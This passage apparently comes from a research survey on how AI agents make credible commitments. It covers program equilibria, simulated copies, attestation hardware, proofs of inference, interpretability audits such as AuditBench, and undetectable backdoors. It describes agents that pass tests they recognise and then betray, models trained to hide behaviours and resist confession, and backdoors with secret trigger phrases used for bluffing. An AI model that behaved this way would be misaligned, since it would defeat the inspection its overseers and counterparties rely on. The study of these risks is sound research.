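Partial information is useless, however, if it leaves out the part that determines behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make their programs take any action without changing what the other side sees, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. Suppose two companies show each other their agents' weights and scaffolding but keep the final instructions private. If those instructions can make either agent cooperate or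 defect, neither company can reward the other for writing cooperative instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents then defect, however much of the rest of the other's system each company has seen.

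## Testing and questioning copies of another agent

An agent that cannot prove anything about another agent's code may still be able to run it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a large neural network may be too hard to interpret for proof-based methods, but that running a copy of it does not require understanding how it works. The tester can also put the copy in situations that have not arisen. In the threat game, Target could tell a copy of Threatener that Target has refused, and watch whether the copy carries out the threat. This assumes that the copy is genuine, which the next section examines.

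### When each agent runs the other

The obvious program for the Prisoner's Dilemma runs the other player's program and copies its move. This works if only one player uses it, but if both do, each program keeps running the other and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends this regress with a program called the grounded FairBot, which has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
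2. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the result.

When two grounded FairBots meet, each copy runs another until one happens to stop at step 1. That copy cooperates, so the copy that ran it cooperates too, and so on up the chain until both players cooperate. This happens with probability 1. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 and 9 when ε is 0.1.

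A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. Against a grounded FairBot, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. Cooperating yields 3, so always defecting does no better when ε is at most 0.5. Programs that defect only some of the time are harder to deter. If ε is 0.5, a program that cooperates or defects on a coin toss receives cooperation 75% of the time and averages 3.125. To keep every such mixture from doing better than cooperation, ε must be at most 1/3.

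The grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld shows how to turn other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) objects that this back-and-forth is wasteful, since two proof-based programs need only enough time to find a proof. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise the pattern and work out the answer without running the whole chain. Filan also finds it sad that the grounded FairBot, like the proof-based one, cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld is less sure that this is a mistake, because a strategic opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those that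 cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that seems to be facing CooperateBot could then be a copy in the second program's test, and if it defected, the second program would defect in the real game. This argument depends on the opponent being strategic, so it gives no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it.

Agents that use different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If PrudentBot is changed slightly to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, it and the grounded FairBot also cooperate.

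### Three or more agents

An agent with two opponents may want to test both, which turns the chain of simulations into a tree. Suppose each of three programs runs both of the others unless it stops at step 1. When ε is 0.1, each copy starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has a one in nine chance of ever finishing. In some games a program can run just one opponent, chosen at random. This fails when a punishment has to target the right player, because a copy that defects may only be punishing someone else.

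Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program fix in advance how deep its simulations will go. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. It counts how many come before the first number below ε and treats that count as its round in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at every earlier round, giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, and then responds to the resulting history. Each copy is at an earlier round than the program that ran it, so the process ends. A program cannot determine how many rounds lie above its own, so it cannot determine whether it is a simulated copy.

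If all the programs read the same random sequence, this method gives a folk theorem for any number of players. Its equilibria cover every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than the others could limit it to. The theorem fails if each program has its own random numbers, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces.

The three pirates get 10 pieces of gold each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by hiring a lawyer each, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Suppose Pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time. The other two run their simulations separately, so each notices with probability at most 3/4, and both notice only 56% of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75, which is more than the 10 from cooperating.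 If the others respond by defecting, Pirate 1 still averages 10.66 because he is first in line for the gold. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by running each other cannot sustain full cooperation in this game. They leave open exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain. Agents that rely on tests therefore have a reason to agree on a public source of random numbers.

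### Paying for a test

Running a copy takes computing power and perhaps expert help, so an agent has to decide when a test is worth running. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do. In their main example, a game of trust, the truster can walk away, which leaves both players with 0, or trust the other player, the trustee. The trustee can then honour that trust, which gives both players 1, or betray it, which gives the truster −2 and the trustee 2. Without tests, the trustee would betray, so the truster walks away.

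Now suppose the truster can first run a copy of the trustee, and then trusts only if the copy honours the trust. Running the copy reduces the truster's payoff by 0.1. The table lists the truster's payoff first.

| | Trustee honours | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Truster walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Truster trusts blindly | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Truster tests a copy first | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |

In equilibrium, the trustee sometimes betrays. If it always honoured trust, the truster would stop testing, and the trustee would then do better by betraying. Both players therefore randomise, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between two options. Let *b* be the probability that the trustee betrays. Blind trust is worth 1 − 3*b* to the truster and testing is worth 0.9 − *b*. These are equal when *b* is 0.05. Let *s* be the probability that the truster tests. Honouring is worth 1 to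 the trustee and betraying is worth 2(1 − *s*). These are equal when *s* is 1/2. So the trustee betrays 5% of the time and the truster tests half the time. The truster's expected payoff is 0.85 and the trustee's is 1.

In this equilibrium, the truster tests half the time however much a test reduces its payoff, because that rate keeps the trustee indifferent between betraying and not betraying. The trustee's betrayal rate is always half the reduction, so if a test takes 0.02 off the truster's payoff, the trustee betrays only 1% of the time. Being able to test doesn't guarantee trust, because there is also an equilibrium in which the trustee would betray at least 90% of the time and the truster does best to walk away without testing.

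Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that simulation can benefit both players. Suppose that if the trustee could openly commit to an action first, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Then, except in some games with ties, simulation that requires few enough resources creates an equilibrium that both prefer to every original one.

These results assume that a test reveals the trustee's exact choice, including the outcome of any coin it tosses. If the copy and the real trustee toss separate coins, the copy can pass the test and the trustee can still betray the truster. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a truster can keep 3 dollars or send them to a trustee, who receives double. A fair trustee returns 4 of the 6 dollars, and a greedy one keeps them all. Suppose the trustee is greedy a quarter of the time, so it earns 3 dollars on average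 when it is trusted. If the truster runs one copy and sends the money when the copy is fair, the trustee is trusted three-quarters of the time and earns 2.25 dollars on average, more than the 2 dollars it would get by always being fair. If the truster runs two independent copies and requires both to be fair, the same trustee earns only about 1.69 dollars, and no other rate of greed would earn it more than 2 dollars.

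### When testing does harm

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate the other player can only help the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of guessing a number the other player has picked. In other games, the ability can hurt the simulator, even when simulating is optional and carries no penalty. In their "commitment game", it creates a second equilibrium in which the simulator gets 1 instead of 2.

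In the threat game, testing a copy of Threatener can leave Target worse off. Suppose Target always runs a copy of Threatener first, tells it that Target has refused, and gives in only if the copy carries out the threat. Suppose too that Threatener cannot tell whether it is the copy. A Threatener that carries out the threat in the test never has to do any real harm, because Target sees the result and gives in. The test gives Threatener a commitment it could not make on its own, and Target ends up with 6 instead of 10.

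Simulation can hurt both players when their cooperation depends on privacy. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The second player would keep its share in an account with a four-letter password. Guessing the password would raise the first player's payoff to 200, but a wrong guess means jail and a payoff of −999. Without simulation, the first player doesn't try to guess, and the business goes ahead. If the first player can easily simulate its partner, it can run a copy, see which password the copy picks and take the money. The partner foresees this and turns the business down, so neither player earns the 100.

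### Simulating the whole encounter

Two agents could watch a simulation of their own meeting before they act, instead of testing each other separately. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) first explain why one simulation is not enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect. The simulated agents can therefore work out that their choices will make no difference.

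The paper's solution is to give the simulated agents a simulation to watch too, and so on down. At each level there is some chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation, which stops the regress. An agent that has watched 40 nested simulations, for example, doesn't know whether it is real or in a simulation that others are watching. Suppose each agent defects if it has seen a defection and cooperates otherwise. An agent that defects has a 1% chance of being real and getting 5. Otherwise, all the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.05 + 0.99 = 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation holds as long as the device runs the next simulation at least half the time.

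Kovarik and colleagues prove that such a game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, for any number of players. The bad equilibria also carry over, including mutual defection and one in which an agent forces another to accept exploitation whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to help in practice, because each side would have to agree to it and could otherwise play the original game. This protects an agent less if somebody can pressure it into taking part.

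A known limit on the number of simulations also destroys cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device can run at most three, an agent that has watched three knows it is real, so it defects. An agent that has watched two then knows its choice won't affect what an agent that has watched three does, so it defects as well. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one or none.

### Copies that recognise a test

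An agent that can tell a test from reality can behave well in the test and betray afterwards. In the trust game, suppose a copy recognises a test with probability δ, and the trustee behaves well only when it recognises a test. Even if the truster always tests, this trustee passes with probability δ and then gets 2, so its expected payoff is 2δ, compared with 1 for always honouring trust. If copies recognise more than half of all tests, no amount of testing deters betrayal. When δ is 1/4, testing can still work, but the truster has to test two thirds of the time, rather than the half that is enough when copies never recognise tests.

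Kovarik and colleagues argue that a test and reality can in principle look identical to an AI agent, because everything it perceives reaches it as a stream of bits. Such tests are easier to build for narrow decisions than for open-ended work. In their example, Alice and Bob might each donate up to $100,000 to a charity if the other gives too. Alice and Bob each send a program to a third party, Cecile, who runs the nested simulations and pays out what the top-level programs decide. The programs receive only a list of numbers and return a number, so if Cecile's computer is secure, they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

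A copy also has to care about the real world. The agents in these models care about nothing else, and a copy cooperates because its choice affects what happens there. Kovarik and colleagues note that such an agent, even if it is a copy, is immune to a kind of threat that the philosopher Adam Elga described. In Elga's example, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made copies of him and will torture any copy that doesn't cooperate. He has a reason to give in because he might be a copy.

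### Why the strong reveal themselves

Agents can also run copies of another agent to learn facts it knows, such as how strong its forces are. Such private information is one of Fearon's explanations for war. Agents can often learn these facts without powerful tools for extracting them, as long as the other agent is able to prove them.

Suppose country B's chance of winning a war is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, all equally likely, and country A offers terms that match its estimate of B's strength. If B never revealed anything, A would estimate 50%. A country with an 80% or 60% chance gains by proving it. Silence then means 20% or 40%, so A's estimate falls to 30%, and a country with a 40% chance now gains by proving that. Only the weakest then stay silent, so A can infer that a silent country has a 20% chance. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with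 Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that it can fail if disclosure has drawbacks of its own, or if others are unsure whether a silent party could have proved anything.

It can also fail when the proof exposes a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which inspectors who measure an army's strength also discover where it is vulnerable. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. B wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so war is worth 50 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. A thinks there is a 1/4 chance that B is strong, and makes a single offer. Offering 50 would always secure peace and leave A with 50. Offering 10 leaves A with 90 if B is weak, but leads to a war worth 10 to A if B is strong. That averages 70, so A offers 10, and a strong B fights.

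A strong B could invite inspectors, and A would then offer 50. But the inspection would also show A which of two places contains B's weak point. If A raided the right place, A would gain 10 and B would lose 15. If A raided the wrong one, A would lose 20, so it raids only when it knows which place is right. Inspection would therefore leave a strong B with 50 − 15 = 35. War is worth 50 to B, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. A would have gained 40 from a peaceful deal at 50, but it can't get one because B doesn't trust it with the information.

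### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is for B to reveal its secrets only to a party that has already bound itself not to misuse them. In their model, each player submits a device that can examine the other players' devices. The device then selects which of the other players will receive its owner's private information and which action to take. In the example, A could submit a device that offers a strong B 55 and never raids, and B could submit one that admits inspectors only if A's device does both. When B is strong, A then gets 45 instead of 10, and B gets 55 instead of 50.

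They prove a folk theorem for such games. The payoffs that can occur in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and "interim individually rational". The second condition means that each player, knowing its own secrets but not the others', expects at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it. The equilibrium works like this:

1. If all the devices are the agreed ones, they disclose everything to each other and carry out the agreement.
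2. If one player submits a different device, the others still share information among themselves but tell that player nothing.
3. They then punish that player, which they can do without knowing its secrets.

The theorem assumes that disclosures are verifiable, so nobody can reveal false information, and that every player can reveal either everything or nothing. The players must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is, and trust a shared source of random numbers. Verifiability is the most important of these assumptions. In earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges, devices could respond to each other but could not verify secrets, so an agreement also had to give nobody a reason to lie. In the example, a weak B would claim to be strong to get 55. That claim fails when A can check it, which makes agreements of this kind possible.

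The devices in the theorem recognise each other by identity, which makes them as brittle as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a version from programs that simulate each other, based on the grounded FairBot. In this version, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching programs. A shared random signal makes all the simulations stop at the same depth, which avoids the endless branching that arises with three or more players. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the results as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack these abilities.

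### Inspectors that forget

After a deal, A would still know where B's weak point is, and its device might not cover every later dispute. B would be safer if the inspector forgot what it had seen. Human inspectors can't forget on demand, but A could send a copy of its AI system to B's base. The copy would examine everything, report only whether B was strong, and then be deleted. The report would have to be very short, because the copy could encode the weak point's location in the wording of a longer one.

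*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses commitments to forget by adding an imaginary pill to standard games. A player who takes the pill forgets chosen information, and the other players can see that they have taken it. For AI systems, Schlegel and Sun propose trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. Such hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running, and the program can delete what it has learned before anything leaves the sealed area. Schlegel and Sun cite a measured slowdown of at most 7% for this kind of protection on recent AI chips. They also warn that attackers have extracted secrets from sealed hardware by observing its timing and memory use. A hidden second copy of the information would also defeat the scheme.

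One use is selling information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer wants to see information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. If the buyer's agent forgets whatever it decides not to buy, the seller can safely show it everything. Schlegel and Sun also describe generals who inspect each other's bases, negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget it.

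Forgetting can also benefit the one who forgets. Suppose a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers will raise its price after a sale, so the customer may refuse a first-day price they would be willing to pay. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, and on the second day charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer buys on the first day only if they would pay at least 0.6. The shop's average revenue is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. A shop that is known to forget charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average, because the customer no longer has a reason to hide what they would pay.

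Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to extortion. In their example, a gang demands money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, because a reputation for recklessness makes later owners pay more. One owner who forgets the gang's record gains nothing, since the gang would still kill that owner to impress the rest. But if all the owners forget together, and the gang sees them do it, the gang has no reputation to protect. Owners then make low offers and the gang accepts them.

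Forgetting can also help someone drive a hard bargain. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer who offers $4,000 for a rug priced at $10,000. Normally each side waits for the other to give way, and becomes more convinced over time that the other never will. A buyer who takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting how long the haggling has lasted never becomes convinced of this, so he keeps holding out. The seller sees that he will and accepts $4,000. The example gives the pill only to the buyer, but a seller with the same pill would have just as much reason to take it first.

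## Checking what a neural network will do

The tests in the previous section work only if the copy is genuine. If Threatener hands over a copy of a more aggressive system, Target learns how that system would respond to a refusal but nothing about Threatener. Even a genuine copy may not be enough, because an agent's actions may not match its code's output. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's example of two robots, an agent's code may output "cooperate" while its hand presses the "defect" button.

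Target therefore needs answers to five questions before it can rely on an inspection:

1. Are these the agent's weights?
2. Are they what is running now?
3. Will they stay in place until the threat or promise falls due?
4. What behaviour do they imply?
5. Does the network's output control the action?

One wrong answer can make the commitment worthless, so small doubts about each answer add up. Suppose Target is 85% sure of each of five answers, its doubts are independent, and Threatener would back down if any answer were wrong. The probability that Threatener carries out the threat is then 0.85⁵, or 44%. Target gives in to a demand of 4 backed by a harm of 8 only if that probability is above 50%, so it refuses. If Target were 90% sure of each answer, the probability would be 59% and it would give in.

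### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a secure formula nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. If an auditor examines Threatener's weights and publishes their hash with the findings, Target can later check that a file it receives is the one the auditor examined. The hash should also cover the agent's scaffolding and standing instructions, since either could reverse the network's behavior.

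A matching hash identifies a file, but Threatener could keep a ruthless network for inspectors and run a mild one. Hardware attestation addresses this with the trusted execution environments described in the previous section:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads into its sealed area.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key whose authenticity the chipmaker vouches for.
3. Target checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects.

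Target then has to trust the chipmaker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, this means trusting that the silicon has no backdoor, that the root keys are secure, that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw and that the cryptography is sound. Attestation also proves only which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

Researchers have published several attacks on this kind of hardware since 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025 that extract secrets from machines the attacker can physically access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors that extracts a root attestation key using software alone. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports another that lets an attacker with brief physical access and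 a device that costs less than $200 forge attestations on one of Intel's systems. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a weakness in how clients connect to attested machines, which means a client can verify a genuine machine but send its data to a different, compromised one.

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their products protect against. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a system for attesting properties of large AI models, excludes them too. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre, where attackers would struggle to reach the machine. It is much less reasonable in bargaining, because the party with physical access may be Threatener, which has the strongest motive to forge the result. An attestation is therefore more credible if the machine is in a building that neither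 side controls.

The cryptography has also become less certain. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether any attestation scheme is affected. They said the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected.

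### Proving that a network gave an answer

A proof of inference lets Target check a network's output without trusting the chip that computed it. The owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, runs the network on an agreed input, and attaches a proof that those weights produced the output. The proof turns each step of the computation into equations between numbers. The owner commits to all the numbers before learning which random combinations of the equations Target will test. If any equation is false, the test almost certainly fails. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

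These proofs have recently become practical for large models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles the same model at about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves longer texts from smaller models.

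| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computing time relative to ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
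| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two ratios use different baselines, so they do not show which system is more efficient. Either system would be too slow to prove every message an agent sends, but an agent may need to prove only a few decisions. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

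Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, because ordinary inference uses rounded decimals and can give slightly different results on different hardware. At 13.7% of positions in a test text, Sable's integer version picks a different next token from the original. A proof about the integer version is therefore weak evidence about an agent that runs the original. Threatener could solve this by running the integer version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version when serving one user, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when serving 32.

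Spot checks avoid this problem and need much less computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes committing to the decimal computation that actually took place and proving only randomly chosen parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling, and reports committing to a full computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to prove a whole inference by a 7-billion-parameter model.

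Spot checks are good at catching a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, since that changes most of the computation, but they are likely to miss a change to a single decision. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every response and still pass. If an owner changes one token in 1,000, 105 random checks have only a 10% chance of including it. That token might change "punish" to "forgive", so a bargaining agent would be better off with a full proof of the decision itself.

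### From the output to the act

A proof of inference shows that the committed network outputs "carry out the threat" when given the input that Target has refused. But Threatener's owner might never give the network that input, or might ignore the output. Song says that such proofs establish that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did what. An attestation describes the software at the time of the check, and the owner can load different software the next day.

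One way to keep the weights in place is to make something valuable depend on them. Sealed hardware could hold the key to an account and release it only to software with the agreed hash, so that a replacement network could not spend the money. Similarly, each robot could have a simple controller that moves its hand only when it receives a valid proof that the inspected network chose that button. Each robot would then have to inspect the other's controller and wiring, which should be far easier to understand than a neural network.

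An owner can defeat most threats by shutting the agent down, since backing down only requires the agent to do nothing. Shutting it down doesn't break a promise not to attack, but a party relying on that promise also has to rule out attacks by helpers the promise doesn't bind, so inspecting only the network that made the promise is not enough. Neither kind of commitment works if the owner can modify the network, which is a reason to involve outsiders, as the next section discusses.

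### What interpretability can establish

Even if Target has the right weights and knows that they control the action, it still has to work out what the network will do. Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *mechanistic* interpretability, researchers look for patterns of internal activity that represent particular concepts, trace how these combine, and change them to see whether the behaviour changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues survey these methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and conclude that researchers' understanding still lags well behind what models can do. They warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected and that safety guarantees based on partial understanding could fail unexpectedly.

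It is easier to show that a network has a disposition than to show that the disposition has no exceptions. An inspector who finds the mechanism that makes Threatener punish refusals can test it by switching it off. But Target also needs to know that no other mechanism would override it, and an inspector who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes this argument about behavioural tests, which can establish limits on what a model does in the test environment but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. The paper acknowledges that evidence from inside the model could also be fragile, because a measurement can be repeatable without capturing what drives the behaviour.

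Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how well inspectors find hidden dispositions in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using various tools and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

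With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target. Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one meant to make models more honest lowered the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use.

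The tools' success depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. On models trained with demonstrations and the stronger method of preventing confessions, it did little better than just talking to the model.

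A newer method looks more promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tried. These were smaller models, chosen from 13 because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour when triggered. An agent that hid a disposition for one crucial occasion would be a harder case. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. In bargaining, however, implanted behaviours may be the ones that matter, because a bluffer would install them on purpose.

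### Behaviour that no feasible inspection would find

Better tools may never find every planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest trainer who wants a network to behave normally except when an input carries a secret signal. They prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable to any inspector with realistic computing power. The assumptions depend on what the inspector can see:

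- An inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find even one input on which the network differs from an honest one. This holds for any ordinary method of training a classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist.
- An inspector who can also read all the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor. This holds only for certain simple networks, and only if the trainer controls the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve. Much of post-quantum cryptography depends on the hardness of similar problems.

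The theorems show that undetectable backdoors are possible, but not that they are common or that someone could hide one in a large language model from an inspector who has its weights.

A backdoor would let an agent bluff. Threatener could train a delegate to punish every refusal unless it receives a secret phrase. Target would inspect the delegate, conclude that it would carry out the threat, and give in. If Target refused anyway, Threatener would send the phrase to call off the punishment. A delegate that makes promises could likewise be trained to break them when it receives a secret phrase. This possibility also hurts sincere agents, because they cannot prove that no such phrase exists.

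The parties could make backdoors harder to plant by training the delegate together. If Target supplied the random numbers and could check every training step, Threatener could not use the theorem's technique for hiding a backdoor from an inspector with full access. A proof of inference would not help, because it shows what a network computed but not how the network got its weights.

### Acting on an imperfect inspection

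An inspection can help even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose 30% of threateners have bound themselves and the rest are bluffing, and an inspection passes 90% of the bound ones and 20% of the bluffers. Out of 100 threateners, 27 bound ones and 14 bluffers would pass, so Target believes that a threatener who passes has a 27/41, or 66%, chance of being bound. Refusing is then worth 10 − 8 × 0.66 = 4.7 to Target and giving in is worth 6, so Target gives in.

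If the inspection mistakes 40% of bluffers for bound systems, 28 of them pass. Target then believes that a system that passes has only a 27/55 chance, or 49%, of being bound, so it refuses. Target switches to refusing at a false-alarm rate of about 39%. AuditBench measures how often inspectors find a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't measure their false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

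A less accurate inspection can be enough for promises, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma with turns a promise needs to be only 1/3 likely to hold. If 30% of promisers are sincere and 90% of those pass the inspection, the first player can rely on a promiser who passes as long as fewer than 77% of insincere promisers also pass.

Whether Target gains from the inspection depends on how threateners respond to it. With no inspection, Target would refuse everyone and get 7.6 on average, because 30% of its refusals would lead to the harm. An inspection with a 20% false-alarm rate raises that average to 8.1. But the inspection also gives threateners a reason to bind themselves, since a bound threatener gets 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.5 on average, while a bluffer gets 0.8. As more threateners bind themselves, Target's average falls, reaching 6 when eight in nine are bound. If no threatener could show that it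 was bound, binding would be pointless and Target would keep its 10.

Bluffers too can train against the inspection once they know how it works, much as Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questions that had previously led them to confess. If that training raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%, the inspection stops working for sincere threateners as well. Target should therefore use a false-alarm rate measured on bluffers who have trained against the inspection.

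A second inspection can restore some of the lost confidence. Suppose each inspection wrongly passes a bluffer 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. A bound threatener passes both with probability 0.81 and a bluffer with probability 0.16, so Target's belief after two passes is 0.243/0.355, or 68%, and it gives in. If one trick fools both inspections, the second adds nothing. Inspectors therefore have a reason to use very different methods and to keep some of them secret.

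### Whether it is easier to inspect or to conceal

Leskelä expects AI systems built with present methods to stay messy and opaque, and doubts that they will be able to interpret each other well. They are also likely to differ from each other far more than humans do, and humans have a shared evolutionary history that adapted them to judging each other's intentions. Understanding why an agent made one decision doesn't necessarily reveal what it will do in a particular negotiation. Splitting an agent into separate modules might make it easier to interpret, but Leskelä doubts that anyone could separate its abilities cleanly enough to rule out a hidden opportunity to cheat.

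Checking is harder when an agent is more capable than its inspector, in general or in just one area, because the agent might be able to use that advantage to hide its intentions. Even an inspector that is much more capable than the agent may be unable to predict the agent's actions. Leskelä points out that no human could look at a snapshot of a salamander's brain and predict the animal's next action, and that researchers have mostly failed to understand the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*.

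The worm may be a misleading comparison. Researchers have a map of its connections but do not know how strong each one is, so they cannot simulate its brain from the map alone. An inspector with an AI system's weights has every connection strength, and can run the system as often as it likes, change any part and see what happens. This suggests that inspecting a neural network may be easier than hiding an intention in it, since the intention would have to stay hidden from every method an inspector might try, including methods that may not exist yet.

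The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either side. In AuditBench, modest extra training made several tools useless, which supports Leskelä. The later success on seven of the same benchmark's models supports the reply, though nobody had trained those models to resist the new method. In both cases people designed the concealment and the models were much weaker than today's best, and the inspectors in AuditBench were not the strongest available. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a contest between two very capable agents. Where ability is very unequal, the stronger agent will probably be able to check the weaker one's commitments, but the weaker agent won't be able to check the stronger one's. A weak Target might then ignore a sincere threat from a strong Threatener because it couldn't tell that the threat was sincere.

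Such agents could use the jointly built system that Leskelä suggests for checking commitments. This arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the agents it examined and keep growing to stay ahead of them, and it might use more resources than their agreements were worth. Agents might also rely on each other's judgement. If A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history, B can vouch for C to A. This requires less computing power, but a single dishonest or mistaken intermediary can make the assurance unreliable.

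### Who would pay to be legible

An agent is legible if others can tell how it will behave. To become legible, it might have to run a less accurate version of itself that uses integer arithmetic, spend resources on proofs, or accept a less capable design that is easier to understand. Whether this is worth it depends on what the agent wants others to see.

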